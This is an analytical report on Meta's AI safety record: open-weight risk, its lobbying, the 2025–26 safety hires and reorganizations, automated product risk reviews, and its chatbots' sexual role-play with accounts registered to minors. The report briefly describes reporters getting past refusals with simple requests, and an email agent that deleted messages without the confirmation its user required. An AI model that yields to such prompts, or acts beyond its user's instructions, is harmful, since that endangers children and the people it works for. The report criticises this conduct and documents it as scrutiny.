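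The lawyer example works because a court makes both sides follow the same procedure and a judge decides between them. But in a biological attack, the attacker chooses the time and place, and the victims cannot protect themselves by owning an equally good AI system if a treatment takes months to develop and produce.

Zuckerberg treats biology separately, and suggests tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of medicines. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases begin to appear. That policy is reasonable for a closed model, but if the weights are open, the attacker would already have a copy before the adjustment.

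Elsewhere he concedes that equal access is not enough, because defenders must always have more power and resources than bad actors. He proposes that companies give the government early versions of new models during training. But he opposes most delays. He calls a lead of even two months "incredibly valuable" and warns that slowing American releases by a single month could let foreign models pull ahead. He also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. That position especially benefits a trailing developer, which has the most to learn from better models.

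### Wang's earlier position

Before joining Meta, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. A paper he co-wrote in early 2025 was closer to the views of Meta's critics than to those of Zuckerberg or LeCun.

They thought a technology should spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They thought AI often belonged in the second category. For example, a new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and power grid and water system operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot easily interrupt service.

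Wang and his co-authors therefore wanted countries to agree never to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. They thought a public release could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to use a biological weapon. They explicitly rejected the argument that open release is safe because AI favours defenders. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2026.

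*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that the United States should build more of its own chips and drones and keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups, but it opposes a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. It predicts that rival states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one country a monopoly, and it compares this deterrent to the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks. It also warns that officials in such a race might accept a ten percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be defeat. LeCun would have considered this discussion misguided.

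Wang may have influenced Zuckerberg's more cautious letter, which Zuckerberg signed within weeks of Wang's arrival. No public account confirms this, and the failure of Llama 4 and the cost of the new laboratory could explain the timing equally well. Any influence on Zuckerberg's general outlook had limits, given what he wrote a year later.

### Opposition to binding rules

Meta's open-weight strategy clearly affected its politics in California. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. As Understanding AI explained, the bill also covered versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned. Meta might have had to certify that no such version would pose "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm", which it could not honestly do. The only way to comply might have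 been to keep the model closed, and some of the bill's supporters thought that was the right result.

Sherman objected in a five-page letter to Wiener that the bill would demand compliance with "standards that don't exist" and place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open source.

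Sherman was right that the tests were immature. But in his complaint about open-source providers, he accepted a central argument against open weights, that a developer cannot guarantee a model's safeguards will remain in place after releasing it. Meta wanted the bill changed for this reason, while the bill's supporters thought the model shouldn't be released.

Meta was not the bill's only critic. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which support open software or open models, shared the bill's general aims but feared that it would harm the open-source community. Microsoft and Google, whose leading models were closed, also sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The article adds that Meta, Microsoft, and Google said little about the bill's protection for employees who report dangerous practices, a provision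 that would have applied equally to open and closed developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Open weights explain less of what Meta did in Europe. On July 18, 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules on transparency, copyright and safety meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). His statement did not argue that open models should be treated differently.

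Meta still had to follow the law after refusing to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Companies that signed could expect more legal certainty, and the others more inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would sign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice*. Twelve days after Kaplan's statement, Zuckerberg promised in his letter on superintelligence to be "rigorous" about reducing risks. The refusal and the promise are compatible if Meta wanted to decide for itself what rigour required, as it had when it wrote the rules of its own safety framework.

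In September 2025 Meta began to spend money on state elections by setting up the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. CIO Dive reports that Meta was worried about restrictive state laws and pointed to more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced that year. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, complained to Quartz of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Inconsistent rules are a real difficulty for any company that operates nationally, but Meta went further than asking for consistent ones and set out to elect state politicians who supported the technology industry.

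Meta eventually pledged $65 million to four super PACs, including $45 million for this one and $20 million for a group in California. The groups had returned $25 million by the end of August 2026, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

Companies ahead of Meta in AI took opposite sides on regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC network that spent heavily in the 2026 primaries. Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to a rival network that says it supports tighter rules. Falling behind therefore does not explain why an AI company or its leaders would oppose regulation.

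## What did the 2025 hiring drive do to safety work?

Meta's 2025 hiring drive brought in safety researchers as well as model builders. By late August, at least six safety researchers had come from Scale AI, the data supplier whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Meta had hired to run its AI work. They joined a safety and evaluations team in the new Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Their recruitment suggests that Meta had not simply given up on safety to go faster. But Meta's leaders said almost nothing about safety when they explained that year's reorganizations to staff, and it is unclear how much authority the new team had.

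### From two teams to one division

Llama 4's poor reception prompted the changes. In May 2025, chief product officer Chris Cox split Meta's generative AI work between two teams. Connor Hayes led an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant and for AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models and the work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. Axios reported that the split was meant to speed up product releases and that nobody lost a job.

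Axios' account of Cox's memo does not mention safety. The people who tested Llama and trained it to refuse dangerous requests presumably followed the models into AGI Foundations, so they would still have worked for the managers whose releases they were checking. Cox wanted to give each team "more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". A safety check by another team is such a dependency. Reducing dependencies makes launches quicker, but writing down the remaining ones could make them harder to skip.

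On June 12 Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 percent stake. Scale supplies training data and helps AI developers test their models. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Wang left to join Meta with a small group of colleagues but stayed on Scale's board. Scale remained an independent company, so its safety researchers did not automatically become Meta employees. O'Brien describes the deal as an attempt to revive Meta's AI efforts as it competes with Google and OpenAI.

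Zuckerberg created MSL on June 30. It combined the Llama teams, the product teams and FAIR with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined him to lead products and applied research. In his memo, Zuckerberg wrote that he was committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way" and hoped to reach the frontier "in the next year or so" (Fortune, 2025).

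Zuckerberg's memo does not contain the word "safety" or any other discussion of risk. He introduced 11 new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI, by what they had built, such as GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI's reasoning models and Google's Gemini. He did not describe any of them as a safety researcher.

Zuckerberg's memo listed the people he considered most important to the new laboratory, and a head of safety was not among them. The omission is limited evidence of his priorities, because the memo was meant to introduce new colleagues and raise morale, and a month later he did write about "novel safety concerns" in his public letter on superintelligence.

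### What Meta paid

Meta had been losing AI staff for a year. Boris Cherny, for example, left for Anthropic and created its coding tool, Claude Code (Fortune, 2025). To reverse the flow, Meta made offers unprecedented in the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was trying to keep his own researchers at the time, so his account is not the most reliable. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) more carefully describes total packages, some of which reportedly exceeded $100 million but were typically spread over several years.

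The largest reported offer was $1.5 billion, to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. He turned it down, according to *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025), but he had joined Meta by October.

These reports do not mention a comparable offer to a safety researcher. An undated Meta job advertisement, *AI Research Scientist*, lists base pay of $184,000 to $257,000 for work on a "Safety Alignment team" in MSL. That figure is not directly comparable with the nine-figure offers, because it excludes bonuses and shares, which make up most of a very large package, and because the advertisement was for an ordinary research post. Most of the people who build models at Meta do not earn nine figures either.

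### The researchers who came from Scale AI

Summer Yue, Scale's vice president of research, was the first known safety hire. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported on July 8 that she had joined MSL to work on safety and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. She had spent six years at Google DeepMind before joining Scale.

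More researchers followed within weeks. Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) reported on August 26 that at least six Scale researchers had announced moves to Meta, which was hiring heavily from Scale for its safety and evaluations team. Yue was probably among them.

Julian Michael may have been another. He led Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) and still held that post in late April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025) listed him as a contributor. Michael now says on his homepage that he works on safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta, but he does not say when he moved. Meta had therefore hired both Scale's head of research and the head of its safety lab.

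Michael's own research differs greatly from that of the Responsible AI (RAI) team, whose best-known work concerned fairness rather than the control of very capable systems. He studies scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. One method he has helped test is debate, in which two sides argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when someone is trying to expose it.

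Meta may have set out to hire safety researchers, or Wang may just have brought people he knew. Scale's spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Business Insider that a small number of employees had moved "as part of the transaction", according to Briefly, a site that condenses news stories. If he was right, these researchers came to Meta because of the deal that was meant to close its gap with OpenAI and Google. Wang had also co-written a paper on catastrophic risks from AI a few months earlier, which makes it more likely that he wanted a safety team and did not merely inherit one.

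A less flattering but also plausible explanation is that people who design hard tests are useful to a developer that wants better models, whether or not it cares about safety. Michael helped create GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that he describes as a contribution to oversight research, and AI companies widely use it to advertise their models' capabilities. Meta had just embarrassed itself with Llama 4's benchmark scores and needed evaluators whom others would believe. This probably explains part of Meta's interest in Scale's staff, but it explains less well why Meta hired people to work on alignment.

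The moves also did not increase the number of safety researchers in the industry. Scale says it has served every leading language model, and some of the people who had studied safety there now worked for one of the developers it supplied.

### What the new team did

A later profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes the work of Felix Binder, a research scientist on MSL's alignment team. He studies "model psychology" and tries to shape a model's values early in training so that they survive the later stages. He also thinks about whether people could have duties towards AI models. His stream in the programme is called "MSL Deep Alignment".

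The Safety Alignment team in the job advertisement works on more immediate problems. Its researchers train models to follow Meta's safety policies and the changing rules of different countries, and they build tools for finding and quickly fixing weaknesses. According to the advertisement, safety work will "empower Meta's most ambitious AI capabilities". It is not clear whether this is Binder's team under another name, part of it, or a separate group.

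Binder's profile also links the alignment team to Meta's Muse Spark safety report. He says some of his work appears in the section on how the model behaves when nobody gives it a specific task. Meta announced the report in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, about seven months after Business Insider counted the hires from Scale. Those hires therefore had time to affect how Meta tested the model.

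By early 2026 Yue's title was director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). That February she became briefly famous for an accident with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage a person's email. She had told it to ask before acting, which had worked on a small test inbox, but in her much larger real inbox it began deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

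Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, then referred to Yue on stage as "Meta's head of AI safety". The accident is weak evidence about Meta's own safety work, because Yue was using another developer's product on her own email. Crawford's description may overstate Yue's position. A director usually ranks below a vice president at a large American company, and the accounts of Yue's appointment do not identify her manager. TBPN Digest describes her as working "alongside" Wang, which could mean that she reports to him directly or only that they work in the same division.

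### The August reorganization and the October cuts

On August 19, seven weeks after creating MSL, Meta divided it into four groups. Wang told staff they had to organize around "the key areas that will be critical to reach" superintelligence, which he listed as "research, product and infra", according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*. Safety was not on the list. It could have been part of research or product, but nobody at the top of the new structure had it as a main responsibility.

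Meta also dissolved AGI Foundations, a team less than three months old that executives had criticized over Llama 4. Glover reports that its members went to three of the four groups. In October, Meta cut jobs in those three groups.

| Group | Leader | Work | Named as a destination for AGI Foundations staff | Job cuts in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training the largest models | No | No |
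| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research | Yes | Yes |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting models into products | Yes | Yes |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel | Data centres and hardware | Yes | Yes |

The leaders of FAIR, products and infrastructure all reported to Wang, who also ran TBD Lab. (Accounts differ on whether Shengjia Zhao, MSL's chief scientist, did too. Goldman says he did, while Glover found no mention of it.) FAIR and the generative AI group had also both reported to one person, Cox, since January 2024, but he was a product executive and did not personally lead the team that trained Llama. Under the new structure, a FAIR researcher who thought TBD Lab's next model was unsafe would have had to take the objection up to Wang, who ran that lab and answered only to Zuckerberg.

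Some features of the new structure could have helped safety work. Wang wanted FAIR to act as an "innovation engine" whose research went straight into TBD Lab's training runs, so a good alignment technique could reach Meta's best model sooner. He was also better informed about catastrophic risk than most product executives. But the arrangement made the safety of Meta's models depend heavily on his judgement. He even had partial control over the size of the safety team, because Meta froze hiring in MSL at about the same time and required his personal approval for any exception, including transfers from elsewhere in Meta.

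On October 22 Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that it kept hiring for TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid newcomers worked. Wang wrote in his memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing". Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs in the company. The passages that Axios quotes do not mention safety.

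A division that had gone through four reorganizations in six months probably had many unnecessary conversations slowing its decisions, but some conversations slow a decision because someone has found a problem. Wang does not distinguish between the two in his argument, and neither Axios nor Bloomberg reports that he exempted safety staff from the cuts.

No figures exist on how many safety staff were among the 600. The Scale researchers would have been protected if their team belonged to TBD Lab, but the accounts of the August memo do not place it in any of the four groups. The remaining members of the old RAI team were probably more exposed. Most of them had moved to the generative AI group, which became AI products and AGI Foundations in May, and others had moved to AI infrastructure. By the end of August, the successors of all these teams, along with anyone from RAI still in them, were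 in parts of MSL that Meta cut two months later. It is not known how many of the former RAI members were still at Meta or whether any had to leave.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for the October cuts. Meta was investing tens of billions of dollars in AI that year and was still recruiting for TBD Lab on the day it announced them. Its leaders had concluded that the older AI teams were too bureaucratic and were not producing the advances they wanted. The effort to catch up therefore led Meta to hire safety researchers in the summer, and in the autumn to cut the parts of MSL where its earlier responsible-AI staff had most likely ended up. (Meta's cuts to the people who reviewed the risks of its consumer products were a separate matter.)

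### LeCun's departure

Yann LeCun left his post as chief AI scientist on November 20, 2025, to start a company, according to the reference page *Meta Superintelligence Labs*. He had reported to Wang since August. Joelle Pineau, the longtime director of Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, had already left, and Rob Fergus replaced her in May. LeCun and Pineau had led the laboratory through the Llama years, and they left within about six months of each other.

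LeCun had called the idea of human extinction through AI preposterous, while Wang had warned in print about losing control of AI. If leaders' views decide how much safety work a company does, replacing LeCun with Wang should have affected Meta's. LeCun's departure cannot explain the hiring of Yue and her colleagues, who arrived in July and August, while he was still chief scientist. Wang's arrival might explain it, but he came as part of the catch-up effort, so the 2025 safety hiring cannot show whether his views or the race mattered more.

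Meta lost its best-known advocate of open research. FAIR had published its work freely for more than a decade, which benefited outside safety researchers. FAIR's new role as a supplier to TBD Lab gave it less reason to keep doing so, whoever was in charge.

### The hires from Virtue AI

Wang had complete control of AI development only until March 2026, when Meta set up an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, who reported to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth. Fortune reported that an internal memo called it "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster", and that many people thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets. Some of the work that shapes Meta's models now took place outside the division with the known safety teams.

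In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three of the co-founders of Virtue AI, along with other members of its staff. The start-up sold security tools for AI, including software for automated red teaming and runtime guardrails, which check what a system does while people are using it. Such tools matter most for agents, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction, or follows one that an attacker has hidden in a web page, can send messages or delete files before anybody notices.

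Meta's internal memo announcing the hires called it "foundational" to keep AI products "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as the company shipped them to billions of people, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. An announcement about hiring security experts would be expected to discuss safety, but this was still a change from June 2025, when Zuckerberg's memo presenting the superintelligence project did not mention it.

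Within MSL, Li and Song report to Friedman, who runs products, while Koyejo reports to Fergus at FAIR. Li and Song therefore work for the executive who wants to launch the products, as most of the RAI staff did after their transfer in 2023. Song's job also appears to be broader than safety. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, gives her title as vice president of AI research and emphasizes her interest in agents that are "economically valuable".

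The published accounts don't establish why Meta hired them when it did. Axios points to concern about AI safety after Anthropic released and then pulled back its latest models, and to the government's growing interest in which models companies should be allowed to offer. That would suggest Meta was responding to outside pressure. Meta was also about to sell agents to a very large number of people, and an agent that leaks its users' data is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The hiring came two months after Muse Spark had brought Meta close to the leaders again, so it also fits the idea that a company pays more attention to safety once it is less desperate to catch up.

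### How large was the safety effort?

The best comparison is between the hires of summer 2025. By mid-August Meta had taken more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Glover cites. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. Scale is not on that list. If none of its six safety researchers is in the larger total, they made up roughly one in nine of the known recruits:

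6 / (50 + 6) ≈ 11 percent

That is a higher share than one would expect from Zuckerberg's memo. But both numbers are minimums, and some of the other recruits may also have worked on safety. The calculation also ignores seniority, pay and access to computing power, and the best-known model builders were probably far ahead in seniority and pay.

The six people known to have come from Scale were a tiny fraction of MSL's several thousand staff, though that total includes product managers and engineers who run data centres. Some existing MSL staff already worked on safety, but Meta has not published how many. The Scale group was also much smaller than the RAI team, which still had about 25 members shortly before Meta broke it up. The two groups did such different work that the newcomers could not have replaced the RAI team even if there had been more of them.

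Meta certainly gained some well-qualified specialists in alignment and evaluation between July 2025 and June 2026, but it is not clear that its safety staff as a whole grew. There are no public figures for the size of the Safety Alignment team or Binder's alignment team, or for how many Virtue AI employees came to Meta with Li, Song and Koyejo. The terms of the Virtue AI deal are also secret.

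## What happened to risk checks on Meta's consumer products?

In 2025 Meta began to replace most human reviews of new features with automated ones. The same year, journalists showed that its chatbots would hold romantic and sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. People who worked on the chatbots described why Meta had relaxed the relevant rule, so this case is better evidence about Meta's motives than the dispersal of the RAI team.

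### From reviewers to a questionnaire

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has supervised Meta's handling of personal information since a 2012 agreement, and a further settlement took effect in 2020, after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta has had to review its products for privacy risks because of this supervision, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

Meta's reviewers also asked whether a new feature could harm minors or help spread misleading and toxic content. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work, and engineers needed the reviewers' approval, though never the RAI team's, to release an update to billions of users.

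In March 2025 Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". Internal documents that NPR obtained describe a plan to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself checks that it has met these requirements before launching. People no longer review projects by default, but the product team can ask them to if a project involves new risks or the team wants advice.

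Suppose a team wants to let chatbots message users first. Under the old process, a reviewer could ask how a lonely 13-year-old might respond and delay the launch until someone had an answer. Under the new process, the question comes up only if the questionnaire covers it or the team thinks of it.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the documents show that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Audits can catch bad decisions, but product teams no longer have to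 wait for a person's approval before launching.

Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". Another former employee called the plan almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who examine Meta's launches regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

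Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work and that companies would need more of it to move quickly and maintain quality, provided that people checked the results. She is probably right about routine updates, to which a human reviewer adds little. The weakness of Meta's plan is that the team that wants to launch a product must now recognize an unusual risk before a human reviewer will look at it.

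Competition was one of several motives. NPR mentions pressure from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, but also notes that the plan came shortly after Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules, when Zuckerberg was trying to win favour with President Trump. Because the European Union has stricter rules for online platforms, decisions about products and data there stayed with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. The FTC's supervision gave human reviewers less protection, perhaps because a duty to review a product does not require a person to do it.

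Meta cut jobs in its risk organization in October 2025, separately from that month's cuts to AI research staff. This left fewer people for the difficult cases that Meta had said it would not automate.

EPIC, a privacy group, argued that an AI system could not assess such risks accurately or make up for flawed company policies. The second point matters most for Meta's chatbots, because any review based on the company's own rules, automated or human, will approve whatever those rules allow.

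### How Meta loosened its chatbots' limits

Meta offers the Meta AI assistant and also lets users create their own chatbot characters. At first it set strict limits on racy conversation, which suited a company that sells advertising and serves all ages. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes how those limits changed.

In 2023 hackers at the Defcon conference competed to make different companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far less likely to misbehave than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. In response, Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, despite staff warnings that this would let minors take part in sexual role-play and let adults do so with characters posing as minors.

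In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg complained that managers were too slow to make the chatbots humanlike. He asked why the chatbots could not use people's profile data, message users first or join video calls, and why they needed such strict limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees.

Safety staff could not reopen the decision on romantic role-play, so they asked for narrower changes that would stop characters from posing as minors and keep underage users away from chatbots capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companion chatbots to older teenagers. After more senior executives joined the effort, he agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teenage accounts from chatbots that other users had created. Meta AI remained open to everyone aged 13 and over. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding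 safeguards.

The Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, beginning in January 2025. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user began by stating an age and school grade. It often refused or changed the subject at first, but the reporters could regularly get past this with a simple request. The chatbots also did this in actors' voices, though Meta had assured those actors that it would prevent such use. Meta's own testers had found the same weakness. An employee wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if a user claimed to be 13.

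Meta called the tests manipulative and described the situation they examined as "not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but it still changed its products, as Fortune (2025) also reported that April. Accounts registered to teenagers got a version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing, and Meta restricted explicit conversations in the licensed voices. These changes depended on the age registered on the account. When the Journal tested again, Meta AI often continued such conversations with users who merely said they were underage.

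The Journal's sources linked competition to a safety rule much more directly than any account of the reorganizations does. They identified the rule, the exception to it, the comparison with rivals that prompted the change, and the warnings that Meta overrode. This is also a clear case of an alignment tax, since making the chatbot safer had made it duller and Meta decided to stop accepting that tradeoff.

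The evidence has weaknesses. The sources are anonymous, and staff heard about Zuckerberg's reaction to Defcon from product managers. His remark about Snapchat and TikTok came about a year after the exception, so it shows his attitude but cannot have caused that decision. He might have disliked a boring chatbot even if Meta had had no rivals.

The Journal found that Meta offered "romantic role-play" and its main competitors did not, while smaller start-ups were filling the app stores with sexualized companions. Meta therefore was not copying the companies with better models. Zuckerberg wanted to be early in a new market for companionship, and the two companies he mentioned had beaten Meta to new kinds of social media.

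### The content standards

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on the internal rules behind Meta's chatbots, in an article that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The 200-plus-page document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined which answers Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. According to the article, members of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

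The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, including admiring comments on the child's appearance. They forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that they also forbade describing sexual acts to a child during role-play. The standards allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to invent a story about a living person's health as long as it added that the story was untrue. The document noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

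Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the revised document.

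The passages seem unlikely to have been simply a mistake. The standards drew very fine distinctions. For one kind of request for a sexualized picture of the singer Taylor Swift, they suggested answering with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Writers who worked at that level of detail had evidently considered what to allow for children, and three departments had approved the result. The passages also remained in place for months after the Journal's article in April, although Meta had by then changed how its assistant treated teenagers' accounts.

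The approvals are also relevant to the argument over independent safety teams, because Meta had an ethicist and a formal review and neither prevented the rule. A reviewer who knows that the chief executive finds the product too cautious may hesitate to object, but nobody has published an account of how these reviewers decided. The date of their approval is not public either, which makes the document weaker evidence of competitive pressure than the Journal's account of 2023.

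Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, pointed out that Meta is in a different moral and technical position when its chatbots produce troubling material than when it lets users post such material. Courts had not yet settled whether its legal position also differs.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and new limits

Within days, on August 18, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, a start-up that offers chatbot characters. SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025) reports that he was concerned about children using chatbots as if they were mental health professionals. A week later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies about chatbots having sexual conversations with children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025).

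In September Senator Edward J. Markey asked Meta to end minors' access to its chatbots and complained that the company had revised its standards only after Reuters made them public. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about the chatbots in September 2023, so Meta had heard concerns from both outsiders and its own staff around the time it loosened the limits.

On October 14, 2025, Meta began limiting teenagers' Instagram accounts by default to material comparable to a PG-13 film, and said the same limit would apply to AI chats. It announced parental controls for chatbots the same week. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocates were sceptical. The article also cited a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, in which more than 70 percent of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly. Teenagers' conversations with companion chatbots therefore seem common,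 even if few resemble the Journal's tests.

The first court to restrict Meta's chatbots did so in a case mostly about social media. New Mexico sued in December 2023, and the case went to trial in 2026. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. On August 6 a judge ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a "public nuisance" and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cite expert testimony that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions.

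New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026), in an interview for *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the judge's order bans romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. The order applies only in New Mexico. PBS reported that it gave Meta no deadline for introducing the new safeguards and that Meta intended to appeal.

On August 26, a federal judge approved a much larger settlement between Meta and 51 states and territories. Meta admits no wrongdoing and will pay up to $17.2 billion according to the agreement's schedules, or about $18 billion according to the company. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for online advertising, teenagers will by default get no more than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., apart from messaging and settings. Torrez told Gioino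 that the settlement lacked New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot conversations.

Meta's agreement with the states restores some outside control over its products. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states, can examine internal records and must approve Meta's plans for correcting any serious weakness. The auditor will also publish a summary of each yearly report. Meta agreed to pay the auditor to check part of its compliance a little over a year after it began letting product teams confirm their own.

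The states soon turned to chatbots. Colorado's attorney general said they "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already drafting a state law on chatbots. About two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

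### Competition or an older habit?

Meta may have treated its chatbots as it had long treated its social networks, by building whatever kept people using them and dealing with the harm later. The Colorado Attorney General dates the states' investigation of social media companies to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The evidence in New Mexico goes back further. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like". In 2019, an internal test found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to suspected groomers, adults who try to win a child's trust to abuse them. According to a June 2023 presentation, the ranking of posts for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

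In both cases, Meta's own staff identified a risk to young people, and the company kept a feature that held their attention. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in New Mexico, testified that Meta could have designed its recommendation systems to serve other goals, such as safety or what users say they value. Meta could likewise have accepted a less engaging chatbot.

Competition most plausibly led Meta to loosen the limits on its chatbots, while its long practice of valuing engagement made romantic role-play look like an acceptable way to respond. That habit explains the timing less well, because Meta's limits were strict at first. The Journal attributed them to the same advertising business that had produced the engagement features, so that business gave Meta reasons for caution as well as for risk. In 2023, Meta became able to compare its chatbot with others, and Zuckerberg did not like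 the result.

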